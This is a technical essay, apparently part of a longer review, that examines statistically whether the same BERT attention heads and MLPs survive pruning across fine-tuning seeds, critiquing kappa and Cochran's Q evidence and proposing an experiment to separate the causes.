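The variation in kappa expected by chance is a firmer reference point. For two random masks of fixed and equal size, kappa varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(*d* − 1), or 0.084 for 144 heads. Averaging over the ten pairs among five runs reduces this to 0.026, so random masks would rarely produce an average kappa above about 0.05. The lowest value that Prasanna and colleagues report for heads, 0.15, is more than five standard deviations above zero. Their values for heads are therefore poor on the conventional scale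 but clearly better than chance. With only 12 MLPs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.095, so an MLP kappa of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

Kappa can be low even when there is a definite set of important parts to find. Nogueira and colleagues generated data with 100 features, of which exactly 50 were relevant and strongly correlated with one another, and drew 100 random resamples. They selected features with the elastic net, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to zero. The setting that best fitted the data had a stability of 0.34. Another setting had a stability of 0.98. It selected all 50 relevant features every time and rarely selected irrelevant ones. Both settings misclassified 14% of examples.

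In that experiment, a right answer existed, but the first setting didn't find it consistently. This was partly because of the selection method and partly because the data was redundant. A method that needs only one of several near-duplicate features may pick a different one each time, and this lowers kappa as much as picking an unrelated feature would. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem. For BERT, a low kappa shows that the procedure doesn't reliably pick the same heads, but not whether the model or the procedure is responsible.

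### How much can five runs settle?

A head's survival frequency over five runs estimates its true survival rate, the share of all possible seeds with which it would survive. An exact 95% interval gives the true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a head that survives all five runs, the lower end of the interval is the rate *p* at which *p*⁵ = 0.025, which is 0.48, so a super-survivor might survive with about half of all seeds. For a head that never survives, the interval runs from 0 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap slightly, so five runs can't rule out that the two heads have the same true rate. For a head that survives three of the five runs, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

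The interval narrows slowly as researchers add runs. Its lower end is 0.69 if a head survives all 10 of 10 runs, and 0.83 if it survives all 20 of 20. To show that a head survives with at least 90% of seeds, researchers would need it to survive about 35 runs in a row, or 72 to show at least 95%.

The list of super-survivors would also change if someone repeated the experiment with five new seeds. A head with a true survival rate of 0.8 survives all five runs only 33% of the time, and a head with a rate of 0.9 does so 59% of the time, so many heads with high survival rates would drop off the list and others would join it. In the invented example, 22 super-survivors are far more than the 4.5 expected by chance, so some heads clearly have high survival rates, but five runs aren't enough to identify which ones.

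Kappa is easier to estimate because it pools all 144 heads. In three simulated cases with 100 features, Nogueira and colleagues found that the estimate was within about 0.05 of the true value with around ten samples, and about 0.01 with around a hundred. They derived a confidence interval from how much each sample contributes to the total. With 100 samples, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

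That interval relies on an approximation for large numbers of runs, and it can be badly wrong with only five. If all five masks have 72 heads and every pair shares 47, as in the example, each run contributes equally and the interval has zero width, even though the true value is not known exactly.

The number of pairs can also make an estimate of agreement look more reliable than it is. Five runs give ten pairwise overlaps, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects four of the ten numbers. Mahale avoids this problem by resampling whole sets of analysis choices instead of pairs when calculating uncertainty. The equivalent for BERT would be to resample runs, but five runs are a very small sample for this.

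The number of repeats varies widely in newer work on circuits. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) by default repeats its search on three resamples of the data and reports the mean Jaccard index over the three resulting pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats its procedure with 40 seeds on each of 100 image classes, which gives 780 pairs per class, and reports a mean overlap of 0.973 (95% confidence interval ±0.0015). Those seeds change the random deletions used in the circuit search while the network stays the same, so the result doesn't show that overlap would be as high across fine-tuning seeds. The number of repeats is still a useful model for a study of BERT.

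Hundreds of repeats give a useful estimate of how often each individual part survives. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while varying several settings of the search. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of circuits, and 7 in more than 80%. Five repeats couldn't have separated the last two groups reliably, because an edge that would appear in half of all circuits over many repeats has a 19% chance of appearing in at least four out of five.

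### Why Cochran's Q can't show that masks are similar

Prasanna and colleagues supplement kappa with Cochran's Q test. They report that the five masks for each task were not significantly similar by this test, although masks from some pairs of seeds were. In its usual form, however, the test does not measure whether masks disagree, so this result would not independently confirm that they do.

The reference page for NAG's *g08alf (test_cochranq)*, a routine in a library of numerical software, describes a table in which several treatments each succeed or fail on the same individuals. The null hypothesis is that all treatments are equally likely to succeed. With runs as treatments and heads as individuals, "success" means that a run keeps a head. If run *j* keeps *C_j* heads, the average run keeps *C̄*, and head *f* survives in *n_f* of the *M* runs, the formula becomes

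$$Q=\frac{M(M-1)\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(C_j-\bar C\right)^2}{\sum_{f=1}^{d} n_f\,(M-n_f)}$$

The numerator of Q depends only on how many heads each run keeps. If one run keeps heads 1 to 72 and another keeps heads 73 to 144, both keep 72, so Q is 0 and the test detects no difference. Kappa for these two masks is −1, the strongest possible disagreement.

The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, confirms this reading by giving the alternative hypothesis that at least two groups have different probabilities of success. A significant Q would therefore be evidence that some runs keep more heads than others. A non-significant Q means only that the test detected no difference in the number of heads kept, which is not evidence that the runs are similar.

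WaveMetrics, a maker of data-analysis software, gives a worked example with five groups and nine blocks. The first and last groups have no successes in common, and the third group has no successes at all. Cochran's Q is 5.57, below the critical value of 9.49, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. But Fleiss' kappa for the same table is −0.12, which means the groups agree less than they would by chance.

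The Q test can also report a significant difference when agreement between runs has not changed. In the invented BERT example, Q is 0 if every run keeps 72 heads. If the runs keep 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84 heads while the survival counts stay the same, Q is 14.4, which is significant, but kappa is still 0.31. Real runs can easily keep different numbers of heads, because each one stops pruning at its own performance limit.

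The test can detect similarity if the table is the other way round, with heads as the treatments and runs as the individuals. The null hypothesis is then that every head is equally likely to survive, and a significant result is evidence that the runs favour the same heads. In this form, Q is directly related to kappa. For masks of equal size,

$$Q=(d-1)\left(1+(M-1)\,\kappa\right)$$

and for masks of unequal size Q is larger than this. The example gives 318, far above the 5% critical value of about 172. The lowest kappa that Prasanna and colleagues report for heads would give at least 229. The critical value is only approximate with five runs, but randomly shuffling each run's survivors among the heads would lead to the same verdict.

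The reversed test would have shown significant similarity on every task, which contradicts the published result. Prasanna and colleagues therefore most likely used the usual form of the Q test, which compares mask sizes. That leaves the kappas and the survival frequencies as the evidence on whether the runs keep the same heads.

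## Do the same heads and MLPs survive in every run?

The same heads and MLPs mostly do not survive in every run. In structured pruning, about 70% of BERT's heads survive some runs on a task but not others, although the runs agree more than they would by chance. In magnitude pruning, nearly the same individual weights seem to survive every time. That stability comes from the pre-trained weights, which fine-tuning barely changes, so it is weak evidence of what a task needs.

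### Structured pruning with five seeds

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned the lowercase version of BERT-base on the nine GLUE tasks, using the same five seeds for every task. Their kappas for head survival lie between 0.15 and 0.32, so knowing which heads survived one run helps a little in predicting which will survive another. If every run kept half of the heads, these kappas would give a head that survived one run a 57.5% to 66% chance of surviving another, compared with 50% if the runs were unrelated.

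The survival frequencies are consistent with the kappas. If about 70% of heads have mixed results, surviving some runs but not others, then about 43 of the 144 survive either all five runs or none. Random pruning would produce about 9 such heads if each run kept half of all heads, and 13 if each run kept 60%. With half of the heads kept, the 70% figure implies a kappa of 0.16 if all the mixed heads survive two or three runs, and 0.44 if they all survive one or four.

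Some of this agreement may be about layers rather than individual heads. On QNLI, the heads that survive most often are in the early and middle layers. As the previous section showed, a moderate preference for half of the layers can produce a kappa of 0.16 even if the heads within each layer are chosen at random, so the lowest published values need not reflect any agreement about particular heads. The 43 consistent heads are harder to explain this way, since the same layer preference would produce only about 25.

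On most tasks, the super-survivors, heads and MLPs together, contain 10–26% of the model's weights. The subnetwork from a single run usually contains 50–70%. If each run kept parts at random at that 50–70% rate, 3–17% of the weights would survive all five runs. The shared core is therefore somewhat larger than expected by chance, but much smaller than the subnetwork from any one run.

The evidence for MLPs is weaker. Rogers, summarising the results of Prasanna and colleagues for The Gradient, gives a single kappa range of 0.1 to 0.3 for heads and MLPs. With only 12 MLPs, random masks can easily produce a kappa of 0.1. On QNLI, MLPs in the middle layers survived most often. This may be a real pattern, but five runs over 12 MLPs can't establish much.

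The Cochran tests add little, because they most likely compared only how many heads the runs kept. If Prasanna and colleagues treated a non-significant result as similarity, their results mean that the five runs kept different numbers of heads, though some pairs of runs kept about the same number. Part of the disagreement would then come from runs stopping at different points, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. Kappa was still 0.68 in the previous section's example, where one run kept 84 heads and the other kept only 60 of those 84.

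Prasanna and colleagues found that every run on WNLI left a completely different subnetwork, and they concluded that fine-tuning had established no consistent link between the task and the pre-trained weights. But the full model does worse on WNLI than always giving the most common answer, so pruning has no real performance to preserve. I would therefore expect the surviving heads and MLPs to be arbitrary, whatever happens on the other eight tasks. The finding that the subnetworks were completely different is also hard to reconcile with the published kappas, which supposedly cover all nine tasks. Unrelated masks would give a kappa near 0, but the published values are 0.15 or more.

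### Do different tasks keep different heads?

Prasanna and colleagues counted the heads that the subnetworks for each pair of tasks have in common. They found that similar tasks don't consistently share more heads, as they should if the surviving heads reflected what a task requires. QQP and MRPC are both about whether two texts mean the same thing, while MNLI is about entailment, yet QQP shares 52–55 heads with each of them. MRPC has more in common with MNLI than with QQP. The overlaps are generally larger than they would be if each task's heads were chosen independently, and MRPC and QNLI share more than half of their subnetworks.

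To interpret these counts, we need to know how many heads each run kept. We can't tell from the earlier figures of 49% for pruning heads with MLPs and 22% for pruning heads alone, because Prasanna and colleagues don't make clear whether the figures refer to the heads kept in an average run or the heads that survive on most tasks.

The overlaps limit how many heads each subnetwork can keep. A subnetwork that shares 52 heads with another must contain at least 52, or 36% of the total. If two subnetworks share 55 heads, their sizes can add up to at most 144 + 55 = 199, an average of 99 each, or 69%. If the overlap for these pairs is also above chance, and the tasks keep similar numbers of heads, the upper limit falls to about 89 heads, or 62%, because two random sets of 89 share 55 on average. The share kept in joint pruning could therefore be 49% but not 22%.

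The next table shows how many heads two runs on the *same* task would share at the lowest and highest published kappas. The published results do not include this comparison.

| Share of heads kept | Heads kept | Shared by chance | Shared at κ = 0.15 | Shared at κ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58 | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| 50% | 72 | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| 55% | 79 | 44 | 49 | 55 |
| 60% | 86 | 52 | 57 | 63 |

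If runs keep about 55% of the heads, two runs on the same task share 49–55 heads, about as many as QQP shares with MRPC or MNLI. If they keep 50%, two runs on the same task share fewer heads than QQP shares with either of those tasks. This is only a rough check because the fraction of heads kept varies between tasks, but it suggests that a new seed may change the mask about as much as a new task does. Calling a head specific to QQP would require runs on QQP to agree with each other more than they agree with runs on other tasks.

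### The same score in another model

There is little independent evidence on whether importance scores depend on the seed. Liu and Chen (2023), in *Picking the Underused Heads*, computed the same score for the encoder heads of BART-large, a language model they had fine-tuned to summarise conversations. The rankings varied across three training configurations with different seeds and learning rates, so they averaged the scores to exclude the heads that varied most. Some heads then stood out as consistently high or low within their layer.

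The averaged scores reflected how much the heads affected performance. When Liu and Chen removed the lowest-ranked heads from a trained model, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, fell by 0.5%, compared with 3.4% when they removed the highest-ranked heads.

This resembles the result for BERT, where some heads rank consistently and others change rank from run to run. But Liu and Chen report no measure of agreement, and the learning rate also changed, so we can't attribute all the differences to the seed. The study supports the general pattern but doesn't show whether BART's heads are more or less stable than BERT's.

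### What a deviation of 0.01 measures

Prasanna and colleagues say that magnitude pruning, by contrast, produces quite stable subnetworks. Its standard deviation across seeds is mostly around 0.01, compared with 0.45–0.55 for most heads in structured pruning. The two numbers measure different things, so the contrast is much less informative than it looks.

Structured pruning keeps or removes each head as a whole, whereas magnitude pruning leaves each head with some share of its weights. On QNLI, every head and MLP lost 42–57% of its weights. No head disappeared in any run, so the runs can't be compared by which heads survived. Kappa would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance would be 100%.

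The share of weights kept can also stay the same when different weights are kept. If every run kept each of a head's roughly 197,000 weights at random with probability 0.5, any two runs would have about half of their surviving weights in common, and the share kept would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√197,000, or about 0.001. The reported deviation of 0.01 is about ten times that, so it is compatible with completely unrelated masks.

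Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, also found that magnitude pruning affects heads evenly. They removed the smallest weights from each of BERT-base's weight matrices separately, and when they removed 60% overall, every head lost between 55% and 65% of its weights. Magnitude pruning therefore doesn't divide the heads into important and unimportant ones.

### Do the same weights survive?

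To tell whether magnitude pruning is stable, we have to compare the masks weight by weight. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, did this for five seeds on MRPC. They applied the original lottery ticket procedure to BERT-base, with the pre-trained weights as starting values, until they had removed 30% of the weights. Any two of the final masks had a Jaccard index of about 0.99.

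Random masks of this size would have an index of 0.54, so the agreement is far above chance. Kappa is about 0.98, compared with 0.15–0.32 for heads in structured pruning. Of the roughly 85 million weights, each run kept only about 300,000 that another run removed. Prasanna and colleagues were probably right that magnitude pruning is stable, although the deviation of 0.01 was not evidence for it.

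This happens because fine-tuning changes the weights very little. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) treated BERT's weights as one long vector and measured the angle between the vectors before and after fine-tuning. Across eight tasks, the angle ranged from about 0.2 degrees on RTE to about 5 degrees on MNLI. Two unrelated vectors with this many entries would be almost exactly at right angles.

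A rough calculation shows why so few weights survive with one seed but not another. Gordon and colleagues report that the weights in most of BERT's matrices are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitude lie within about 0.015 of zero. In the MRPC runs, the learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell to zero over about 345 training steps. The optimiser typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less at each step, so a weight would move by about 0.0035 if every step pushed it in the same direction. In practice, many steps cancel out, so the movement is much smaller. Only weights that start very near the cut-off can therefore end up on different sides of it in different runs.

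However, MRPC is close to the best case for stability. Training on MNLI takes 36,816 steps, over a hundred times as many as MRPC, and Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that the distance the weights move grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Masks for MNLI should therefore differ more between seeds than masks for MRPC.

Results from Gordon and colleagues indirectly limit how much the masks from two runs can differ. They ranked the weights by size before and after fine-tuning on five tasks, including MNLI. The average weight moved by 0.8% of the ranking on CoLA at the lowest learning rate and by 4.1% on MNLI at the highest, and large weights moved less than small ones. Masks made before and after fine-tuning differed by less than 6%. If every run stays that close to the same pre-trained mask, two runs can differ by at most about 12%. With 60% of weights removed, the masks were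 much the same after 12 passes over the data as after three.

Changing the task has a limited effect too. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) used iterative magnitude pruning on the GLUE tasks and on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The masks for different tasks shared more than 90% of their removed weights. The paper didn't compare seeds, but masks for the same task are unlikely to differ much more than masks for different tasks.

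### Stability without much information about the task

A mask based on the sizes of the pre-trained weights would be identical in every run, because every run starts from the same weights. It would also be identical for every task, so it could not show what a particular task requires. The masks made after fine-tuning are nearly as similar across runs and tasks.

BERT's large pre-trained weights clearly matter. Chen and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of the weights by magnitude and retrained the rest on MNLI, reaching 82.6% accuracy, about the same as the full model. When they removed 70% at random, accuracy was 67.5%. It is less clear whether fine-tuning on a task adds much to the choice of which weights to keep.

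Gordon and colleagues found that choosing which weights to remove before fine-tuning, without any examples from the task, worked at least as well as choosing them afterwards. With 60% of weights removed, average accuracy over five tasks was 85.6% either way. With 70% removed, it was 83.9% for pruning before fine-tuning and 82.7% for pruning after. The comparison slightly favours early pruning, because those models had extra pre-training to recover from the loss of weights.

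The best counter-evidence comes from transfer experiments by Chen and colleagues, who took a mask from one task, reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and trained the subnetwork on another task. With 70% of weights removed, the masks from only three of eleven tasks performed as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. This is surprising because the masks for the GLUE tasks and SQuAD are over 90% alike, and it may mean that the small difference between them contains useful information about the task.

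I doubt it contains much. Many of the failures were narrow. When Chen and colleagues allowed a loss of 2.5 percentage points, seven of the eleven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks. The mask that transferred best came from predicting hidden words, which is BERT's pre-training task, and it did as well as the target task's own mask every time. Pruning the pre-trained weights with no further training gave a mask that transferred about as well as the best one from GLUE or SQuAD.

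Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that masks other than the stable one can work. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty that pushed different weights towards zero for each seed, which made the masks much less alike. On MRPC, a single subnetwork averaged 83.8% accuracy with ordinary magnitude pruning and 83.2% or 83.5% with two versions of the penalty. On STS-B, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. Ordinary pruning keeps the same weights across runs because they start out large, even though other selections perform about as well on these two tasks.

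The masks look very different when the task determines them. Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze BERT's pre-trained weights and trained only a mask and the final task layer, so they could adapt the rest of the model only by switching weights off. On RTE, switching off 1% of the weights gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, switching off 12.9% gave 81.5%, compared with 84.3%.

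On MNLI, these masks removed weights that were on average about ten times as large as those removed by magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Radiya-Dixit and Wang compared the masks for different tasks in a first-layer matrix that was among the most heavily pruned in BERT, and found little more overlap than chance would produce. They concluded that each mask is unique to its task. But they did not compare masks from different seeds on the same task, and they found good masks at many levels of pruning, so the masks from two runs on one task might have overlapped just as little.

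## Why do different heads survive from one seed to the next?

Fine-tuning changes the direction of BERT's weights by at most about five degrees, but if two runs on the same task each keep half of the heads, they differ on roughly two heads in five. The pruning procedure adds no randomness, since it always produces the same mask from the same model and examples. The runs must therefore differ before pruning starts, and something must turn that difference into a different mask.

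The fine-tuned models differ from seed to seed, and any score measured on a limited number of examples contains some error. Near-equal scores, interchangeable heads and step-by-step removal can each magnify a small difference that already exists.

### Most heads have similarly low scores

Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to the distribution of importance scores. In their plot of the scores for CoLA in the first round of pruning, most heads have similarly low scores and a few score much higher. They write that in any round, most heads and MLPs score low and "could all be pruned with about equal success".

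When many heads have similar scores, small changes in score produce large changes in rank. Suppose 100 heads have scores spread evenly from 20% below a typical value to 20% above it. Neighbouring scores are then 0.4% apart, so a head whose score changes by 2% moves five places.

The published kappas indicate how large the changes between runs must be. If scores follow a normal distribution, each run keeps the top half in a single step, and the scores in two runs have a correlation of *r* across heads, then

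$$\kappa=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

A kappa of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, and a kappa of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. On this simplified account, lasting differences between heads explain about a quarter to a half of the variance in scores, and the rest is specific to each run.

Crowded scores explain why a modest disturbance is enough to change which heads survive, but not what causes the disturbance. The published plot is also limited evidence of crowding, because it shows one task in the first round, when the procedure removes only the 14 lowest-scoring heads. The final mask depends on how crowded the scores are several rounds later. Rogers leaves open whether most heads are redundant or the scores are too insensitive to tell them apart.

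Heads may be close in importance partly because training is short. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model after each pass over its training data. After the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the model's score. That model started from random weights, so the result may not carry over to BERT, which is already pretrained and usually gets about three passes of fine-tuning.

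Some heads do stand out. *Self-Attention Attribution* reports that the scores of BERT's heads correlate between datasets for similar tasks, and the highest-scoring heads are roughly the same across those datasets. This is compatible with a low kappa, because a few extreme values can dominate a correlation, whereas kappa weights all 144 heads equally. In *Know What You Don't Need* (2020), removing random heads before fine-tuning gave different results depending on which heads were removed, which also suggests that some matter more than others.

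### Heads that can replace one another

Two heads can both score low because each makes the other unnecessary. In this invented example, heads A and B both detect the word "not" in a film review, and the model needs that information to answer correctly. If ξ_A and ξ_B are their mask variables, the loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-4(\xi_A+\xi_B-0.5)}\right)$$

| Heads switched on | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Score of each remaining head |
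|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| only A, or only B | 88% | 0.127 | 0.48 |
| neither | 12% | 2.127 | – |

While heads A and B are both present, either looks dispensable. Once one is pruned, the other's score rises almost fiftyfold, so it is less likely to be pruned in later rounds. Each run keeps whichever head scores slightly higher at first, so one run may keep A and the next B. The two masks then differ on both heads, even though the two subnetworks do the same thing.

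If BERT consisted of 72 such pairs and every run kept one head from each pair at random, kappa would be 0 even though no run lost any function. The published results are closer to a mixed case in which 30% of heads have the same outcome in every run and the other 70% form interchangeable pairs. With half of the heads kept, kappa would then be 0.3, and about 66% of heads would survive some of five runs but not others. Prasanna and colleagues found kappas of 0.15–0.32, and about 70% of heads survived some runs but not others. But the expected numbers would be the same if the heads in the interchangeable pairs instead did nothing useful and survived at random, so the masks alone can't establish redundancy.

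If pruning removes both heads that perform the same function in the same round, the model loses that function. The seed then affects which functions the subnetwork can perform, as well as which heads perform them.

Two papers offer direct evidence that BERT's heads resemble one another. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared how heads distribute attention over the same words and found that heads in the same layer tended to be similar. It suggests attention dropout as a possible reason, since randomly zeroing some attention weights during training may encourage the model to develop redundant heads. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared each head's attention with that of its closest match in the previous layer and concluded that most heads have a similar counterpart there. In 24-layer BERT, the best-matched heads had a similarity of around 0.8.

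However, heads with similar attention patterns aren't necessarily interchangeable. Two heads can attend to the same word and pass on different information about it, because each transforms its input with its own matrices. A stronger test is to remove heads and measure how well the others compensate.

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (2020), Budhraja, Pande and colleagues removed heads from BERT-base at random, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs. They left the MLPs in place and averaged the results over three random choices of heads.

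| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 83.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| 90% | 75.1 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 87.1 |

Removing a random half of the heads lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average. The adjustment was also spread across the remaining heads. In the experiments that removed whole layers, the average change in attention weights differed by less than 10% between any two layers. But these models could adapt to the missing heads through training, whereas the pruned BERTs in the seed comparison got no further training. The experiment therefore shows that heads can take over from one another after training, not that they were already duplicates.

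*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) draws a related distinction between two meanings of a head's importance: the effect of removing it while the other heads stay fixed, and the effect of removing it when they may adapt. In the invented example, A has almost no importance in the first sense because B is still there. Importance scores measure something close to the first sense, so they are poor at identifying functions that BERT carries out in more than one head.

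### Each removal changes the later scores

The procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the choice that looks best in each round and never restores a part. If two runs remove different heads in the first round, they compute their second-round scores on models with different parts missing. Reaching 72 heads takes about five rounds, so an early difference can affect the choices made in several later rounds.

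The effect of removing head *j* on the derivative for head *i* is approximately

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_i}\right|_{\xi_j=0}\approx\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_i}\right|_{\xi_j=1}-\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \xi_i\,\partial \xi_j}$$

The last term is the interaction between the two heads. If it is zero for every pair, the order of removal hardly matters. For A and B it is 0.04, so the remaining head's score should rise from 0.01 to about 0.05. It actually rises to 0.48, because the loss curves much more sharply further from the full model. A method that accounts for local interactions can therefore still miss most of the effect.

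*A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) first chooses a mask while ignoring interactions, then goes through each layer and swaps a removed head for a kept one whenever that lowers an estimate of the loss that includes interactions within the layer. These swaps can reverse a poor early choice, which the greedy procedure can't do. But the method assumes no interaction between layers, so it would miss a pair like A and B if they were in different layers.

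Heads and MLPs interact as well. More heads survive when pruning also removes MLPs, and in the same experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, the share of surviving MLPs rose from 50% to 75% when pruning also removed heads. Two runs that remove different MLPs in the first round may therefore differ considerably by the second. The experiment shows a strong interaction but doesn't measure how much of the disagreement between seeds it causes. Researchers could test this by making every run remove the same MLPs in the same order and seeing how much kappa rises.

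### Scores come from a limited number of examples

An importance score is an average over the development set, so it has a sampling error. If a head's derivative follows a normal distribution around zero, the standard error is 0.76/√*n* of the score, where *n* is the number of examples. That is 4.5% for RTE (277 examples), 2.6% for SST-2 (872) and 0.5% for MNLI (20,000).

The real errors are probably larger, because a fine-tuned model is confident and correct on most examples, and on those the derivative is close to zero. If only one example in ten has a non-negligible derivative, the error rises to 13% on SST-2 and 23% on RTE.

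Whether such errors matter depends on how far apart the heads' true scores are. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 12% of their average, and researchers score one SST-2 model on two independent samples. By the earlier formula, an error of 2.6% would give a kappa of about 0.8 between the two masks, while an error of 13% would give about 0.3, which is within the range for different seeds. Sampling error could therefore be minor or as large as the whole observed effect, depending on quantities that Prasanna and colleagues don't report.

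*PLATON* (2022) accounts for this kind of noise when pruning individual weights during training. It scores the weights on small random batches, and the scores vary from batch to batch and as training progresses. The method averages each score over time and measures how far the latest value is from that average. It treats a large gap as a sign that the score is not yet reliable, and allows for this uncertainty when ranking the weights.

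The five BERT runs on each task shared a development set, so limited data can contribute to the differences between their masks only indirectly. The examples with large derivatives are the ones that are difficult for a particular model, and they vary from run to run. A head could therefore have the same average importance in two models over all possible reviews but different scores on the 872 in the SST-2 development set.

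### The fine-tuned models differ

With the data fixed and the procedure free of randomness, the disagreement in the BERT study must start with the models. The task layer is an obvious place to look, because its starting weights are random. For a task with two possible answers, let *v* be the final vector that summarises the input, *w*₀ and *w*₁ the task layer's weights for the two answers, *p* the predicted probability of the second answer, and *y* either 1 or 0 depending on whether that answer is correct. Then

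$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=(p-y)\,(w_1-w_0)$$

The derivatives for the heads come from passing this gradient back through the network, so every importance score depends on it. A head scores high if its output moves *v* along *w*₁ − *w*₀. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of a right angle, so different seeds initially give high scores to heads that move *v* in different directions.

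On a small task, training does little to remove this difference in starting direction. According to Dodge and colleagues, the task layer's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the MRPC runs by Kobayashi and colleagues, a weight could move by at most about 0.0035, which would turn the layer's direction by roughly 14 degrees. Training on MNLI takes over a hundred times as many steps, so the starting direction may matter much less there.

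This would also explain why the importance of heads varies so much between runs even though fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Prasanna and colleagues found that attention patterns after fine-tuning are much the same as before it. The heads probably do similar work in every run, but how much the model's output depends on each one varies. Nobody appears to have tested this by fixing the task layer's starting weights and checking whether the same heads survive.

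Dodge and colleagues separated the effects of initialisation and data order, but they measured validation scores rather than which heads survive pruning. They combined 25 task-layer initialisations with 25 data orders on MRPC, RTE and CoLA, and 15 of each on SST-2. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score in percentage points.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
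| Only data order varies | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Only initialisation varies | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| Both vary | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |

They concluded that initialisation and data order contribute comparably, but the two contributions don't simply add up. If they did, and were equal, fixing one would lower the standard deviation by 29%. On RTE it fell by only about 4%. The average effects of particular initialisations and data orders together account for at most about 14% of the variance there, and the rest depends on the combination.

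Dodge and colleagues also reported that some seeds are better than others, based on significance tests comparing the best and worst seed for each task. Choosing the extremes after seeing the results makes the differences look more significant than they are. Among 25 seeds with no real effect, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value of around 0.01, and five of the eight published p-values are about that size. One initialisation ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which is less likely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues found no consistently better seed in a smaller test of five seeds on 13 tasks.

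Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, argue that different sources of randomness have such similar effects because training magnifies any disturbance. They trained an image classifier 100 times for each source. Whether they varied the initial weights, the data order, the random alterations to the images or tiny rounding differences in the software, two models disagreed on 10.5–10.7% of test images. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variation.

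If BERT behaves in the same way, either initialisation or data order would be enough to change which heads survive, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is responsible. But Summers and Dinneen trained their networks from scratch, and their image classifier made 500 passes over the data. Fine-tuning is much shorter and starts from weights that all runs share, so small differences have less opportunity to grow. The optimiser may matter too. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of the size of the starting weights largely disappears in image classifiers trained with Adam, the type of optimiser used for BERT.

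Later work also found that the large spread in scores depended on the number of training steps rather than the number of examples, although many researchers had blamed failed runs on small datasets. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed with the usual three passes over the data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, the spread returned almost to its original level.

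They traced the failures to optimisation. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers were close to zero, so those layers barely learned and the training loss stayed at the level of guessing. To fix this, they restored the optimiser correction that Zhang and colleagues also found missing, and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points on RTE, from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC and from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA. They attributed the remaining variance to generalisation, since runs with almost the same training loss still had different development scores.

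Failed runs are unlikely to explain why different heads survive. Mosbach and colleagues observed no fine-tuning instability in BERT-base, the size that Prasanna and colleagues pruned. The unpruned models in the pruning study also had similar scores across seeds, with a standard deviation of three points on RTE and one point or less on the other tasks except WNLI.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

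Researchers could settle why different heads survive by comparing what happens when they prune one model on different data and when they prune different models on the same data. They could fine-tune BERT with 20 seeds, draw 20 random samples from a large set of labelled examples, and prune every model on every sample. The 400 rounds of pruning would need no further training. Every mask should keep the same number of heads, such as 72, so that differences in size don't affect the comparison.

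The score of head *h* in the model from seed *s*, measured on sample *d*, then has four components:

$$I_h(s,d)=\mu_h+a_h(s)+b_h(d)+e_h(s,d)$$

Here μ is the head's average importance, *a* is the lasting effect of the seed, *b* is the effect a sample has on every model, and *e* is an effect specific to one model on one sample. Pruning one model on many samples gives a spread that comes from *b* and *e*, while pruning many models on one sample gives a spread that comes from *a* and *e*.

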